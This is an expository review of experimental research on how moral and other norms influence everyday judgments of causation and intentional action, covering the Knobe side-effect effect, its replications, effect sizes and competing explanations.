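# How Moral and Other Norms Shape Judgments of Intention, Cause and True Self

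## Factual-sounding questions and how a moral influence on them is measured

Psychologists and philosophers have found that people answer some questions about what happened differently depending on whether they approve of it. Suppose two tenants, Dana and Lee, each switch on an electric heater, and the fuse blows because it can carry only one. In one version of the story, the house rules allow both tenants a heater; in the other, only Lee is allowed one. In experiments with stories like this, people who read that Dana broke the rules tend to agree more that Dana caused the power cut than people who read that both heaters were allowed, although the heaters, the fuse and the timing are the same.

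A descriptive question seems to be only about how things are, not whether they are good or permitted. "Did Dana cause the power cut?" is descriptive, while "Should Dana have left her heater off?" is not. Most of the research concerns three descriptive questions: whether someone caused an outcome, whether someone did something intentionally, and whether a trait is part of who a person is deep down.

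Readers of the heater story know who switched on what and why the fuse blew. They only have to decide whether Dana's part in it falls under the word "cause." Deciding whether a case falls under a word is a classification judgment, like deciding whether a tall stool is a chair. Two people can agree on every detail and still classify differently. Even the same number can count as "many" in one description and not in another. *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action*, Cova's review of experiments on the word "intentionally," gives the example of a school fire in which five of ten children die and five survive. Most people said yes when asked whether many children died, and no when asked whether many survived.

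Such results surprised researchers because much of psychology had likened ordinary thinking about minds and causes to science. Joshua Knobe, a philosopher and cognitive scientist at Yale, describes this view in *Person as Scientist, Person as Moralist* (2010). On this view, people first gather evidence about what an agent wanted or what an event depended on, and they pass moral judgment afterwards, if at all, so moral judgment should not affect that first step.

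### Valence, side effects and norms

Valence is whether people judge an outcome, an act or a trait good or bad. Rain that ends a drought has positive valence, and rain that floods a cellar has negative valence. A side effect is a consequence that the agent foresees but does not aim at. Someone who mows the lawn at seven in the morning to have the day free, knowing that the noise will wake the neighbors, wakes them as a side effect. (The best-known experiment in the field, about a company chairman whose program affects the environment, compares a bad side effect with a good one.)

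A norm is a standard that an event can meet or break. In *Cause and Norm*, Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) distinguish statistical norms, prescriptive norms and norms of proper functioning (functional norms). A statistical norm is what usually happens, and a day much colder than the season's average breaks one. A prescriptive norm is what people ought to do according to morality, law or a rule such as an office policy. Interrupting a speaker breaks one in most lecture halls. A functional norm is how a thing is meant to work. A failing kidney breaks one, as does a smoke alarm that stays silent in a fire.

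An event can break one kind of norm without breaking others. Phillips and Kominsky (2017), in *Causation and norms of proper functioning*, wrote a story about a vending machine whose lever was meant to deliver an eraser but regularly delivered a broken pencil as well. Each malfunction broke a functional norm but not a statistical one, because it happened all the time, and the professor who pulled the lever had done nothing wrong. Phillips and Kominsky also asked participants how likely the malfunction was and whether the professor had acted wrongly, to check that they saw the story this way.

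In everyday thought, people mix the different kinds of norm. Bear and Knobe (2017), in *Normality*, asked one group of people for the average amount of various things, such as daily hours of television, a second group for the ideal amount and a third for the normal amount. People put the average at about four hours of television and the normal amount at about three. The normal figure fell between the average and the ideal on 14 of the 20 topics. This mixing makes it hard for experimenters to vary only one kind of norm. A reader who learns that the rules forbid Dana's heater may assume that she seldom uses it, which would make switching it on unusual as well as forbidden. Experimenters could hold the statistical norm fixed by adding that both tenants run their heaters every evening.

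Breaking a prescriptive norm can also lead to a good outcome, as when a driver speeds and so arrives in time to help a choking child. Experimenters use cases like this to find out whether the norm violation or the valence of the outcome affects people's answers.

### Matched pairs

The heater story is a matched pair, meaning two versions of a story that differ only in valence or in which norm someone breaks. Knobe describes a real pair about an emergency doctor named Bennett. His patient, a homeless man, is unconscious and on a respirator, and will die within two weeks without ever waking. In both versions, Bennett wants the man to die and disconnects the respirator for that reason, and the man dies quickly. In the first version, Bennett thinks that the man deserves to die with dignity. In the second, he thinks that a "bum" should not be taking up his time and resources. Readers chose whether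 it was better to say that the doctor "ended" the man's life or "allowed" it to end. They tended to choose "allowed" for the first version and "ended" for the second.

Each reader saw one randomly assigned version. With enough readers, random assignment makes the two groups similar on average in their politics, their attention and their understanding of the word "allow." A difference in answers too large to be due to chance must then come from the words that differ between the versions. In Bennett's case, those words concern his motive. The act and the death are the same in both versions, so if "ending" and "allowing" are purely descriptive, it is hard to see why his motive should matter.

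That is good evidence that the change in the text changed the answers, but it does not show that moral judgment did so directly. Readers who learn one thing about a character guess at others, so someone who reads about the contemptuous Bennett might suspect that he was hasty about the prognosis. To show a direct effect, the two versions would have to be what the political scientists Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, call information equivalent, meaning that they leave readers with the same beliefs about the background of the story. Experiments often fail this test. For example, labeling a country "a democracy" changes where readers think it is.

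This problem has already arisen in research on causation. In a 1992 study by the psychologist Mark Alicke, readers judged a driver who speeds home and collides with another car. In one version he is hurrying to hide an anniversary present for his parents, and in the other to hide a vial of cocaine from them. Readers rated the driver with the cocaine as more of a cause of the crash. But Güver and Kneer (2025) report in *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias* that when the philosopher Justin Sytsma repeated the study, the two versions also gave readers different impressions of how well the man could drive. A poor driver plausibly does contribute more to a crash, so at least part of the difference Alicke found may have a factual explanation.

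In *Reversing the side-effect effect*, Uttich and Lombrozo argue that behavior that conforms to a norm reveals less about a person's mind than behavior that breaks one. People follow rules for many different reasons. If Uttich and Lombrozo are right, the bad version of a story will often give readers more evidence about a character's mind than the good version, however carefully the experimenter words it. Outcomes can have a similar effect. In *Mental states*, Kupfer and colleagues (2026) cite work by Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery in which observers inferred more carelessness when the harm was severe. The observers also favored harsher penalties for severe harm when the analysis held perceived carelessness constant, so an outcome can influence judgments both through the facts people infer from it and more directly.

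Experimenters can write the missing fact into both versions. They can also ask readers what they inferred and check whether the answers still differ once the analysis accounts for those inferences. Both remedies are incomplete. Readers may not believe what a story tells them (Cova points out that a character who says he does not care may not convince everyone), and experimenters cannot ask about every fact that a reader might have filled in. Another approach is to give the same text to readers with different moral views and compare their answers. Knobe cites a study in which pro-life participants were more inclined than pro-choice participants to regard seeking an abortion as a cause of what followed. But participants were not randomly assigned to these groups, which surely disagree about more than morality.

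### Ratings, designs and effect sizes

The simplest experiments ask a yes/no question and compare how often people answer yes. Others use a rating scale, usually with seven points from complete disagreement to complete agreement, which can reveal differences that a yes/no question would hide. In one experiment that Knobe reports, a character says that profits should be the goal and that another foreseen outcome is not the concern. Readers disagreed that the character was "in favor of" the outcome when it was good and were near the midpoint when it was bad, so their answers differed even though neither group agreed. A third format, used in the Bennett study, asks people to choose among several descriptions. The choice of descriptions can affect the result, and Cova argues that researchers should first test a new format on cases that nobody disputes.

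To compare results across studies, researchers often report Cohen's *d*, which expresses the difference between two average ratings in units of how much individual ratings spread out:

$$d = \frac{M_1 - M_2}{s}$$

Here $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the two averages and $s$ is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a rating from its group's average (with two groups, researchers pool the two standard deviations). If readers rate "Dana caused the power cut" at 5.0 on average when the rules forbid her heater and at 3.8 when they allow it, with a standard deviation of 1.5, then *d* is 1.2 divided by 1.5, or 0.8. With a standard deviation of 2.4, the same gap would give a *d* of 0.5. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Even at 0.8, the two groups' ratings overlap a lot. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the "forbidden" version gives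 a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the other version about 71% of the time.

A study can show each person one version of a story (a between-subjects design) or both versions, which lets people compare them (a within-subjects design). Güver and Kneer ran the same study both ways, and the design greatly affected the results. In their story, Mark is smoking at a music festival when Lauren, who runs the stage effects, launches colored powder over the crowd. Neither knows that the powder can burn. It ignites on his cigarette and injures several people. In the baseline version, Mark breaks no rule. In the others, he breaks a ban on smoking, breaks a ban on going topless, or ignores a request that everyone wear a green cap for a world-record attempt. The table gives the effect of each breach, compared with the baseline, on agreement that Mark caused the injuries.

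| What Mark breaks | *d*, each reader sees one version | *d*, each reader sees both |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on smoking | 1.01 | 0.70 |
| Ban on going topless | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| Request to wear a green cap | 0.45 | 0.04 |

The dress code and the cap had nothing to do with the fire, yet they raised ratings of Mark as a cause among people who saw only one version. Among people who saw both versions, the effect nearly disappeared, and more than 70 percent gave Mark the same causal rating with and without the irrelevant breach. Güver and Kneer conclude that people reject the influence of an irrelevant rule when they can notice it. That seems plausible, but showing the two stories side by side also makes the experimenter's change obvious, and some readers may have matched their ratings to look consistent.

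The two columns calculate *d* slightly differently. The test statistics and sample sizes that Güver and Kneer report imply that the second column divides by the spread of people's *changes* in rating rather than the spread of the ratings themselves. When most people do not change their rating, that spread is small, which tends to raise *d*. The difference in calculation is therefore unlikely to explain the drop.

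### Four explanations

Suppose inferred facts do not account for the whole difference, and readers still rate Dana as more of a cause when the rules forbid her heater. Researchers have offered four main kinds of explanation for the remaining difference.

According to the competence account, evaluation is part of how the concept properly works. Someone who applied the word "cause" carefully and without ill will would still treat the two versions differently, because Dana's breach of the rules helps make her the cause.

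Defenders of the bias account hold that the concept is descriptive and that blame or approval distorts how people use it. On this account, readers who disapprove of Dana overstate her part in the power cut to justify blaming her.

According to the ambiguity account, the question has a descriptive reading ("Did Dana's action help bring this about?") and an evaluative one ("Is Dana answerable for this?"), and people answer the evaluative one. They can do so without being mistaken about the fuse or the meaning of "cause."

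On the pragmatic account, people choose an answer for what it would convey, such as blame, rather than for its literal truth. Knobe compares this to answering a questionnaire that asks whether there is a bathroom in the building. Someone whose only bathroom has been out of order and boarded up for three years may well tick "no," even though they know the room exists.

Different authors use different names for these accounts. Güver and Kneer use "Pragmatic View" for what this report calls an ambiguity account, the proposal by the psychologists Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann that "cause" has two meanings. They use "Responsibility View" for a competence account on which calling someone the cause is close to calling that person responsible.

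Which explanation is right matters to anyone who treats human answers as a record of fact, such as a court that asks jurors who caused an injury or a developer who trains an AI system to report what a person would say. An insurer, for example, might have two hundred statements about who caused the power cut and want to learn about the wiring. If the bias account is right, the statements contain an error, which the insurer might reduce by having people compare cases before they answer. If people were answering a question about responsibility, or choosing their words to convey blame, it might be enough to ask a plainer question, such as whether the fuse would have blown if Dana had left her heater off. The answer would be the same for Lee. If the competence account is right, more careful witnesses would not help, because people who use the word "cause" correctly already take the house rules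 into account.

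## Calling a side effect intentional

Much of this research began with an experiment in a public park in Manhattan. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, randomly assigned 78 people there to read one of two short stories. In the harm version, the vice-president of a company tells the chairman of the board that a new program will raise profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies, "I don't care at all about harming the environment," and says he only wants profit. The company starts the program, which harms the environment as predicted. In the help version, the program helps the environment, and the chairman says he does not care about helping it.

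Each reader rated, from 0 to 6, how much blame or praise the chairman deserved and said whether he had intentionally harmed or helped the environment. Of those who read the harm version, 82% said that he had harmed it intentionally. Of those who read the help version, only 23% said that he had helped it intentionally. (The statistics that Knobe reports fit two groups of 39, with 32 people saying yes in the first and 9 in the second.)

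Knobe then wrote a military version to test whether the result depended on people's ideas about corporations and pollution. A lieutenant orders a squad to the top of a hill. In the harm version, the sergeant warns him that this will move the men into the enemy's line of fire and that some will die. In the help version, the move will take them out of the line of fire and save them. In both versions, the lieutenant says he doesn't care what happens to the soldiers and only wants the hill. Knobe asked 42 people in the park. Of those given the harm version, 77% said the lieutenant intentionally put the soldiers in the line of fire, while 30% of those given the help version said he intentionally took them out of it.

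Across the two experiments, people gave the harmful characters an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame and the helpful ones 1.4 for praise. Those who gave more blame or praise were more likely to say "intentionally" (a correlation of 0.53). Knobe suggested that the difference in blame and praise might cause the difference in answers about intention. Researchers have since debated this and other explanations.

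The result went against the view that whether someone did something intentionally depends only on that person's aims, beliefs and skill. Knobe had helped to build the case for that view. In 1997, he and the psychologist Bertram Malle found that people explained the word "intentionally" in terms of belief, awareness, desire, intention and skill, and concluded that people call an effect intentional only when the agent was trying to bring it about. In 2003, Knobe called this conclusion too hasty. The philosopher Alfred Mele had argued that it is always wrong to call a side effect intentional, but he gave up that position after reading an early version of Knobe's paper. The philosopher Michael Bratman already allowed that some side effects are intentional. But the two chairmen have the same aim, foresight and professed indifference, so a theory that considers only these things should give the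 same verdict on both. Knobe did not think a majority of park visitors could settle the philosophical question. He accepted that people might ordinarily call some side effects intentional and be wrong.

Moral considerations also affect how much skill people require before they call an action intentional. Cova describes another of Knobe's experiments, in which Jake fires a rifle at a target to win a contest. When Jake is an expert marksman, 79% say that he hit the bull's-eye intentionally. When his hand slips and the shot goes wild but hits the bull's-eye anyway, 28% do. In a second pair of stories, Jake shoots at his aunt to inherit her money. Here 95% say that he killed her intentionally if he is an expert, and 76% still say so if his hand slips. The slip lowers the figure by 51 points for the contest but only 19 for the killing. Jake was trying to hit what he hit in all four stories, so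 morality affects how people apply the word "intentionally" to goals as well as side effects.

### Bad, forbidden or costly

Harming the environment is morally bad, breaks a norm that many people hold, and is a downside of the chairman's plan. To find out which of these features matters, researchers wrote stories in which a side effect has some of them but not others.

In a case that Knobe published in 2007, a chief executive in Nazi Germany considers changes that will increase profits. In one version, the changes will also violate a "racial identification law" meant to help the authorities send people to concentration camps. In the other, they will fulfill its requirements. The executive does not care about the law either way. As Cova reports, 81% of readers said that he intentionally violated the law, and 30% of those who read the other version said that he intentionally fulfilled it. Presumably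 most readers thought it better to break such a law than to obey it. If so, they were readier to say "intentionally" of the better outcome, because it broke a rule that they themselves reject. (Breaking a Nazi law was also dangerous, so readers may have thought of the violation as a cost to the executive.)

In other stories, nobody breaks a rule or does anything wrong. Knobe and Mendlow wrote about Susan, the president of a computer company, who approves a program that will increase sales in Massachusetts and decrease them by a smaller amount in New Jersey. Three quarters of readers said that she intentionally decreased sales in New Jersey. Cova describes a later version by Wright and Bengson, which adds a matching story where New Jersey sales increase. Most readers said that the chairperson intentionally decreased sales there in the first story, but most denied that she intentionally increased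 them in the second. Yet they did not blame her for the decrease more than they praised her for the increase.

In another paper titled *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action*, the philosopher Edouard Machery (2008) went further and removed almost everything from the story except the cost. A thirsty man named Joe orders the largest smoothie in the shop. In one version, the cashier tells him it now costs a dollar more. In the other, the cashier tells him it comes in a commemorative cup. Joe says he doesn't care and just wants the biggest smoothie. Among 126 students at the University of Pittsburgh, 95% said Joe intentionally paid the extra dollar, and 45% said he intentionally obtained the cup. Most called his action neutral rather than blameworthy or praiseworthy, both for paying the dollar (90%) and for getting the cup (81%). Machery argues that people regard costs as things we take on intentionally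 to get a benefit, and that the chairman's harm to the environment is another such cost.

One objection is that Joe pays the dollar *in order to* get the drink, which makes the payment a means and not a side effect. The payment might still count as a side effect, since Joe does not order a smoothie for the purpose of spending an extra dollar. But the stories do differ, because Joe has to hand over the dollar to get the drink, while the chairman could have made his money just as well if the environment had escaped harm. Machery agrees that the objection calls for more experiments.

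Machery's second experiment used a runaway trolley. John hits a switch to save five workmen, knowing that the trolley will kill a sixth on the side track. In the comparison story, hitting the switch saves the five and a dog. Of those who read the first story, 56% said that John intentionally caused the workman's death, while 23% of those who read the second said that he intentionally saved the dog. Most people in separate groups judged the acts appropriate (81% and 93%), so Machery concludes that moral judgment cannot explain the gap. That conclusion seems too strong, since a death is a bad outcome even when it is appropriate to cause it. The stories also differ in that John thinks he doesn't care about saving the dog but has no such thought about the workman.

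People don't always say that an agent brought about a side effect intentionally, even when it is bad for him. Cova discusses a story in which a terrorist plants a bomb in a nightclub to kill Americans, then reluctantly defuses it when he discovers that his son is inside. Saving the Americans means giving up what he wanted, but most people deny that he saved them intentionally.

People do not always call a bad side effect intentional. Hindriks reports in *Normativity in Action* that when Guglielmo and Malle had the chairman call the harm unfortunate, the share of people who said he caused it intentionally fell from 87% to 40%. In a story by Mele and Fiery Cushman, a woman fills in a pond to prevent a mosquito infestation and deeply regrets that this will sadden the children who play there. Most readers said she did not intentionally make the children sad. The chairman's indifference therefore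 matters, but indifference has less effect when the outcome is neither good nor bad. Hindriks cites a case by Thomas Nadelhoffer in which a hunter knows that his shot will scare off an eagle and does not care. Only 35% said he intentionally caused the eagle to fly away.

### Replications, ages and countries

Knobe's first two samples came to 120 people, all in one park. The largest international test since then was part of *Many Labs 2*, in which Klein, Vianello and colleagues repeated 28 published findings with 15,305 participants from 36 countries and territories. About half of the 125 samples received each experiment. By the usual test of statistical significance, only 15 of the 28 findings replicated, including the chairman experiment, which had a larger effect than in the park. *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications,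 gives an effect size (*d*) of 1.75, compared with 1.45 for the original, and lists a second successful replication from 2018. With a *d* of 1.75, a reader of the harm version would give a higher rating than a reader of the help version about 89% of the time.

In *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026) added the two stories to a German household survey that selects respondents at random from the population. Even a large international sample may consist mostly of people who are easy to recruit, which random selection avoids. Of the 1,152 people who read the harm version, 90.5% said the chairman intentionally harmed the environment. Of the 1,143 who read the help version, 7.5% said he intentionally helped it. The 83-point difference is larger than in nearly all earlier studies.

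Hindriks cites an experiment by Alan Leslie and colleagues that found the effect in four-year-olds. Cova lists studies that found it in people with Asperger syndrome and in patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex, who have weaker emotional reactions. These results suggest that the effect does not require an adult's knowledge of corporations or strong outrage.

Evidence about culture is thinner than the number of translations suggests. The participants in an often-cited study of Hindi speakers, for example, were students in South Asian clubs at Princeton and Yale, as Schmidt-Petri and colleagues point out. In *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, Rasouli Manesh tested eight harm stories and eight help stories on 416 university students in Iran, 26 per story, and found no side-effect effect in any of them. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because two groups of 26 would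 almost always reveal a difference close to Knobe's. The stories themselves, the Persian word for "intentional" or the students' culture might explain the result. The reported statistics make it hard to tell, because the chi-square values for the harm stories (106.87) and the help stories (39.45) don't directly compare the two. This single failure does not outweigh *Many Labs 2*, but it is a good reason not to call the effect universal.

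Another possible weakness is that so many studies use the chairman. In 2021, psychologists published an experiment in which 78 students at two English universities each read 24 different stories, some with harmful side effects and some with helpful ones. The stories described the characters who caused them as either good or bad people. The students rated harmful side effects as more intentional than helpful ones, whether the character was good or bad. In a second experiment, the researchers varied who was harmed or helped. Students rated harm to a sympathetic recipient, such as disabled children, as more intentional than harm to an unsympathetic one, such as imprisoned murderers. But they rated help as more intentional when the recipient was unsympathetic. As in the Nazi-law case, a side effect that benefits someone can seem intentional if people think it should not happen.

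Klein and colleagues also repeated a 2009 study by Yoel Inbar and colleagues, who had reasoned from Knobe's finding that if people call bad side effects intentional, their answers could reveal disapproval they do not openly express. The 44 people in the original study judged a director's action more intentional when it encouraged gay men to kiss than when it encouraged couples in general to kiss (4.36 against 2.91 on a seven-point scale). In the replication, with 7,117 people, the averages were 3.48 and 3.51. Researchers therefore cannot assume that judgments of intention will reveal hidden moral attitudes. The replication does not count against the chairman result, since the participants may not have disapproved of gay men kissing.

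### Who shows the effect

About one in ten German respondents did not call the harm intentional, nor did nearly one in five of the people Knobe asked in a park. Researchers have tried to explain such differences by personality. Several American studies found a larger effect among extraverts than among introverts. In a national sample of 295 Americans, the correlation between extraversion and the gap between a person's two answers was 0.20, so extraversion accounted for about 4% of the variation in that gap.

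Schmidt-Petri and colleagues found no link with extraversion or any of the other "Big Five" personality traits (agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience). Their sample was nearly eight times as large, but each German respondent saw only one story and could answer only yes or no. When nine people in ten give the same answer, there is little room for personality to make a difference. Any link with extraversion seems weak.

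Some social characteristics mattered more. The gap between the harm and help answers was about 20 points smaller among first-generation immigrants than among people without a migration background, and about 11 points larger among managers than among people in other jobs. It was also somewhat smaller among people who belonged to a religious community. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues had no firm predictions and did not correct for the number of comparisons, so some of these differences may be due to chance. All the personal characteristics together added almost nothing to their statistical model, and people's answers depended almost entirely on which story they had read.

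### Asking the question differently

Someone who thinks the chairman harmed the environment knowingly and callously cannot say so when the only options are yes and no. Guglielmo and Malle therefore asked readers of the harm version to choose whether he harmed the environment willingly, knowingly, intentionally or purposefully. Cova reports that 86% chose "knowingly" and 1% chose "intentionally." The side-effect effect might therefore come from forcing people to answer a badly chosen question.

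Cova tried the same format on a story in which the chairman harms the environment as a means to his profit. Most philosophers agree that people use their means intentionally, but readers rarely chose "intentionally," which suggests that the format discourages people from choosing the word even where it should apply. A simpler problem is that choosing the best description does not commit anyone to rejecting the others, just as someone who says that a child sprinted does not deny that the child ran.

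Other critics start from the pragmatic account, which holds that people say "intentionally" because denying it would seem to excuse the chairman. If that is right, people should stop saying it once they can condemn him in another way. Early attempts to show this largely failed, but Matthew Lindauer and Nicholas Southwood reported success in 2021. They asked readers of the harm version to rate the statement that the chairman did not harm the environment intentionally, but that he did so knowingly, was morally responsible and deserved blame. Other readers rated a plain denial of intention in either the harm or the help version. People accepted the longer denial about as readily as they accepted that the chairman in the help version did not *help* the environment intentionally. Lindauer and Southwood concluded that they had eliminated the effect.

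In *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?*, Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler doubt that people who accepted the long statement believed its first clause, that the chairman did not act intentionally. These people may have agreed because the rest of the statement condemned him. To check, Sytsma and colleagues wrote four statements. Each said that he acted "intentionally" or "not intentionally", and either accepted or rejected his knowledge, responsibility and blame. When 67 people ranked the four, 52% put first the statement that he acted intentionally and was to blame, and 21% put first Lindauer and Southwood's statement, that he did not act intentionally but was to blame. Both statements condemn him, so the need to condemn him cannot explain the preference.

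In their next study, some people rated all four statements and others rated only one. On the pragmatic account, people should agree less that the chairman acted intentionally when they can see another way of blaming him, but agreement hardly changed. In a third study, 54 people first rated a statement that he was responsible and should be blamed, and then a statement that he acted intentionally. They still tended to agree with the second statement, and nobody accepted the first while rejecting the second.

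These are fairly small studies of people who answered an online advertisement for a free personality test, and none of them included the help version. But the German survey supports the same conclusion. Its respondents first rated the chairman's blame on a scale that ran up to "most severe blame," and nine in ten still said he harmed the environment intentionally. If people said "intentionally" only because they had no other way to blame him, that figure should have been much lower.

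Sytsma and colleagues also report a result that is a problem for their own side. Of the 50 people who rated all four statements, half agreed both that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally and that he "did not intentionally" harm it but was to blame. Perhaps the word "but" led them to read the denial as "not *merely* intentionally," as when someone says a cook didn't make dinner but prepared a feast. Or perhaps "intentionally" has a narrow sense that requires a motive and a broader one that requires only knowledge, and people switched between them. Either way, someone who says the chairman acted intentionally may also accept a sentence that seems to deny it.

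The wording of the stories may also matter. Knobe describes his two chairman stories as almost identical except for "harm" and "help," but the vice-president also says "but" before mentioning the harm and "and" before mentioning the help. Readers could take "but" as a sign that the vice-president is objecting, which the chairman then dismisses. This difference cannot explain the whole effect, because in the second of the 2021 experiments the researchers introduced both harmful and helpful side effects with "and also," and students still rated the harmful ones as more intentional. The characters in that experiment also did not say "I don't care," only that they were unable to be concerned with the side effect.

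In *Experimental philosophy, ethnomethodology, and intentional action*, Lymer and Blomberg object more broadly that Knobe interprets his results through an abstract summary that differs significantly from what participants read. The summary describes a chairman who foresees a side effect and is indifferent to it, whereas in the story a colleague tells him about it and he dismisses it aloud. McGuire (2014) argues that the Knobe effect may show only how people use words like "intentional" in thought experiments. That worry is hard to dismiss because every experiment described here concerns an invented character.

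### How large and how general the effect is

The best estimates of the effect's size come from the chairman story, which may produce an unusually large effect. In an online experiment, the same participants read about the chairman and about a university dean who changes the admissions criteria to attract attention, not caring that this will harm (or help) deserving applicants who lack money. On a seven-point scale, agreement that the chairman acted intentionally averaged 5.6 for harm and 2.0 for help. For the dean, the averages were 5.6 and 4.6. These figures give a *d* of about 2.1 for the chairman and 0.5 for the dean. The side-effect effect appears in many stories, but the 59-percentage-point difference Knobe found in the park is a poor guide to its size in a new one.

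The gap also seems to shrink when people can compare the two chairmen. The philosophers Shaun Nichols and Joseph Ulatowski gave both stories to the same participants. Roughly a third said that both chairmen acted intentionally, a third said that neither did, and only the remaining third said that the harm was intentional and the help was not, which implies a gap of about 33 points. People who said that a chairman acted intentionally tended to explain their answer by mentioning what he knew, while people who said that he didn't tended to mention what he wanted.

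The effect has persisted through rewording when people judge whether the chairman acted "intentionally," but a question about his future behavior can produce a different result. Cova, Emmanuel Dupoux and Pierre Jacob found that people were more willing to say that the chairman *desired* the side effect when it was harmful. Yet people did not think that the chairman who harmed the environment was more likely than the chairman in the other version to harm it deliberately for no further reason.

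## Why bad side effects are called intentional

Philosophers and psychologists have proposed more than a dozen explanations of the side-effect effect. They disagree about how readers of the chairman's story reach their answer. In his review, Cova tests the explanations against four findings from other stories. The gap appears even when nobody does anything wrong (the sales in New Jersey) and when a character breaks a norm that readers reject (the Nazi law). People are less willing to say "intentionally" when the character feels regret. And Jake's lack of skill affects their answers less when he kills his aunt than when he wins a contest. Explanations that fit the chairman's story tend to conflict with at least one of these findings.

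### Blame and what an answer conveys

Nadelhoffer and Alicke hold that blame distorts people's judgments of whether the chairman acted intentionally. Readers see him knowingly harm the environment and want to blame him. Blame is easier to justify if he acted intentionally, so they say that he did. They feel no similar urge to praise the chairman who helps the environment, so they judge him by the usual standard and notice that he was not trying to help. On this account the difference is a bias, and the concept of intentional action is itself purely descriptive.

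People who call a harm intentional also tend to assign more blame for it. In the German survey by Schmidt-Petri and colleagues, people who called the harm intentional gave the chairman an average blame rating of 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 6, and those who denied it gave 3.7. This difference does not show which judgment came first, and the second group still blamed the chairman a good deal without feeling they had to call the harm intentional.

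The New Jersey story is harder to reconcile with the account, because readers said "intentionally" even though they had little blame to justify. Wright and Bengson therefore replaced blame with responsibility, since a company president can be responsible for a harmless drop in sales. Their rule of thumb is that someone responsible for an outcome must have brought it about intentionally. Cova answers with a study by Tiziana Zalla and Marion Leboyer of people with Asperger syndrome. These participants gave the helpful chairman a lot of praise, which implies that they held him responsible, but they still called the harm intentional more often than the help, as other participants do.

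According to the pragmatic account, developed by Fred Adams and Annie Steadman, readers know that the chairman did not intend the harm and say he caused it intentionally only to avoid seeming to excuse him. Denying that the other chairman helped intentionally excuses nobody, so readers answer that question literally. On this account too, the concept of intentional action is descriptive. *How to cancel the Knobe effect* (Lindauer and Southwood, 2021) provides the best evidence for it. The paper's longer statement let people deny intention while condemning the chairman, but follow-up experiments by Sytsma and colleagues make it doubtful that people believed the denial.

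In *Intention, Intentional Action and Moral Considerations*, Knobe tried to avoid the word "intentionally." People explain an action with "in order to" only if they think it was intentional. They would not say, for example, that someone who tripped on the way to the refrigerator tripped "in order to get a beer." Knobe therefore asked 77 people in a Manhattan park how it sounded to say that the chairman harmed (or helped) the environment "in order to increase profits," on a scale from −3 (wrong) to +3 (right). The harm sentence averaged 0.6 and the help sentence −1. The pragmatic account gives no reason to expect this difference, because calling a sentence odd does not excuse anyone. The result is modest, since 0.6 is close to the midpoint. Some people may also have taken the harm sentence to mean that harming the environment was how the chairman made his money.

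A second experiment in the same paper seems to me stronger evidence against both accounts. Knobe asked some people whether the chairman harmed the environment intentionally and others whether it was his *intention* to harm it. In the harm version, 87% said yes to the first question and only 29% to the second. In the help version, the figures were 20% and 0%. Someone who wanted to condemn the chairman, or to avoid excusing him, could have done so just as well by saying that harm was his intention, but most people didn't say that. Each group had only about 16 people, but the difference is large.

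### What readers infer about the chairman

Even if the answers are sincere, they might reflect an ordinary judgment about the chairman's mind. Uttich and Lombrozo argue that breaking a norm reveals more about a person than following one. Almost any executive would accept a profitable program that also helps the environment, so readers learn little about the helpful chairman from his decision. The chairman who harms the environment goes ahead after a warning that would make many people hesitate. Readers infer that he cares unusually little about the harm, or even wants it, and then apply a descriptive concept of intentional action to what they have inferred.

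Readers do seem to doubt that the two chairmen are equally indifferent. Cova, in *Intentional action and the frame-of-mind argument*, asked Americans how far they agreed that the chairman *wanted* the side effect, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 3.78 for harm and 1.37 for help. The inference account also fits an experiment by Kirfel and Phillips (2022), who repeated twelve earlier studies of norm violations and varied whether the agent knew about the norm. The violations had much less influence when the agent did not know, as one would expect if they matter as evidence about the agent's mind. (Kirfel and Phillips favor another reading, which is that people are less likely to imagine an ignorant agent acting differently.)

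But the inferred desire does not account for the whole gap. Guglielmo and Malle wrote a version in which the chairman is delighted to help the environment. Readers rated his desire to help at 3.67, about the same as the original chairman's desire to harm, 3.55. Yet 56% said the delighted chairman helped intentionally, while 87% said the original one harmed intentionally. If only the agent's attitude mattered, these percentages should have been similar. Cova reports that later studies found the same pattern. Uttich and Lombrozo may well have identified part of the effect, but their account leaves the difference of 31 percentage points unexplained.

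Chandra Sripada explains the difference by what the chairman fundamentally values. On his deep-self account, readers infer these values and call the side effect intentional if it agrees with them. Judging by how he talks, the chairman presumably cares little about nature, so the harm fits his values and the help does not. The concept of intentional action is descriptive on this account too, because readers compare the outcome with the agent's values rather than their own.

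Sripada and Sara Konrath found that readers' moral views no longer predicted their answers once the analysis controlled for the values readers attributed to the chairman. Cova reports that moral views still made a difference in his own data after he controlled for such factors. The account fits some awkward cases well. The terrorist who defuses the bomb does not value American lives, and the woman who fills in the pond does not value making children sad, so the account implies that neither side effect is intentional, and most people agree. It fits Machery's smoothie buyer much less well. Nearly everyone said he paid the extra dollar intentionally, and it is hard to believe they thought he was deeply committed to paying more for drinks.

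### Costs and reasons

The smoothie story was the main evidence for Machery's trade-off account, which holds that readers call the harm intentional because they see it as a cost of making the profit. They don't call helping the environment intentional because it isn't a cost. On this account, the concept of intentional action is sensitive to trade-offs but not to morality, since a morally neutral cost, such as paying an extra dollar, has the same effect as environmental harm.

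The philosopher Ron Mallon asked whether the reader or the agent decides what counts as a cost. If the reader decides, the account fails on the Nazi law, because few readers would count breaking it as a cost. If the agent decides, the account has trouble with the terrorist. Saving Americans is a heavy cost to him, but in one of Cova's experiments only 23% said that he saved them intentionally. The account has the same trouble with the pond story, in which Cova compared the woman who deeply regrets upsetting the children with one who doesn't care about it. Upsetting them is a greater cost to the regretful woman, so her side effect should seem more intentional, but readers found it much less so.

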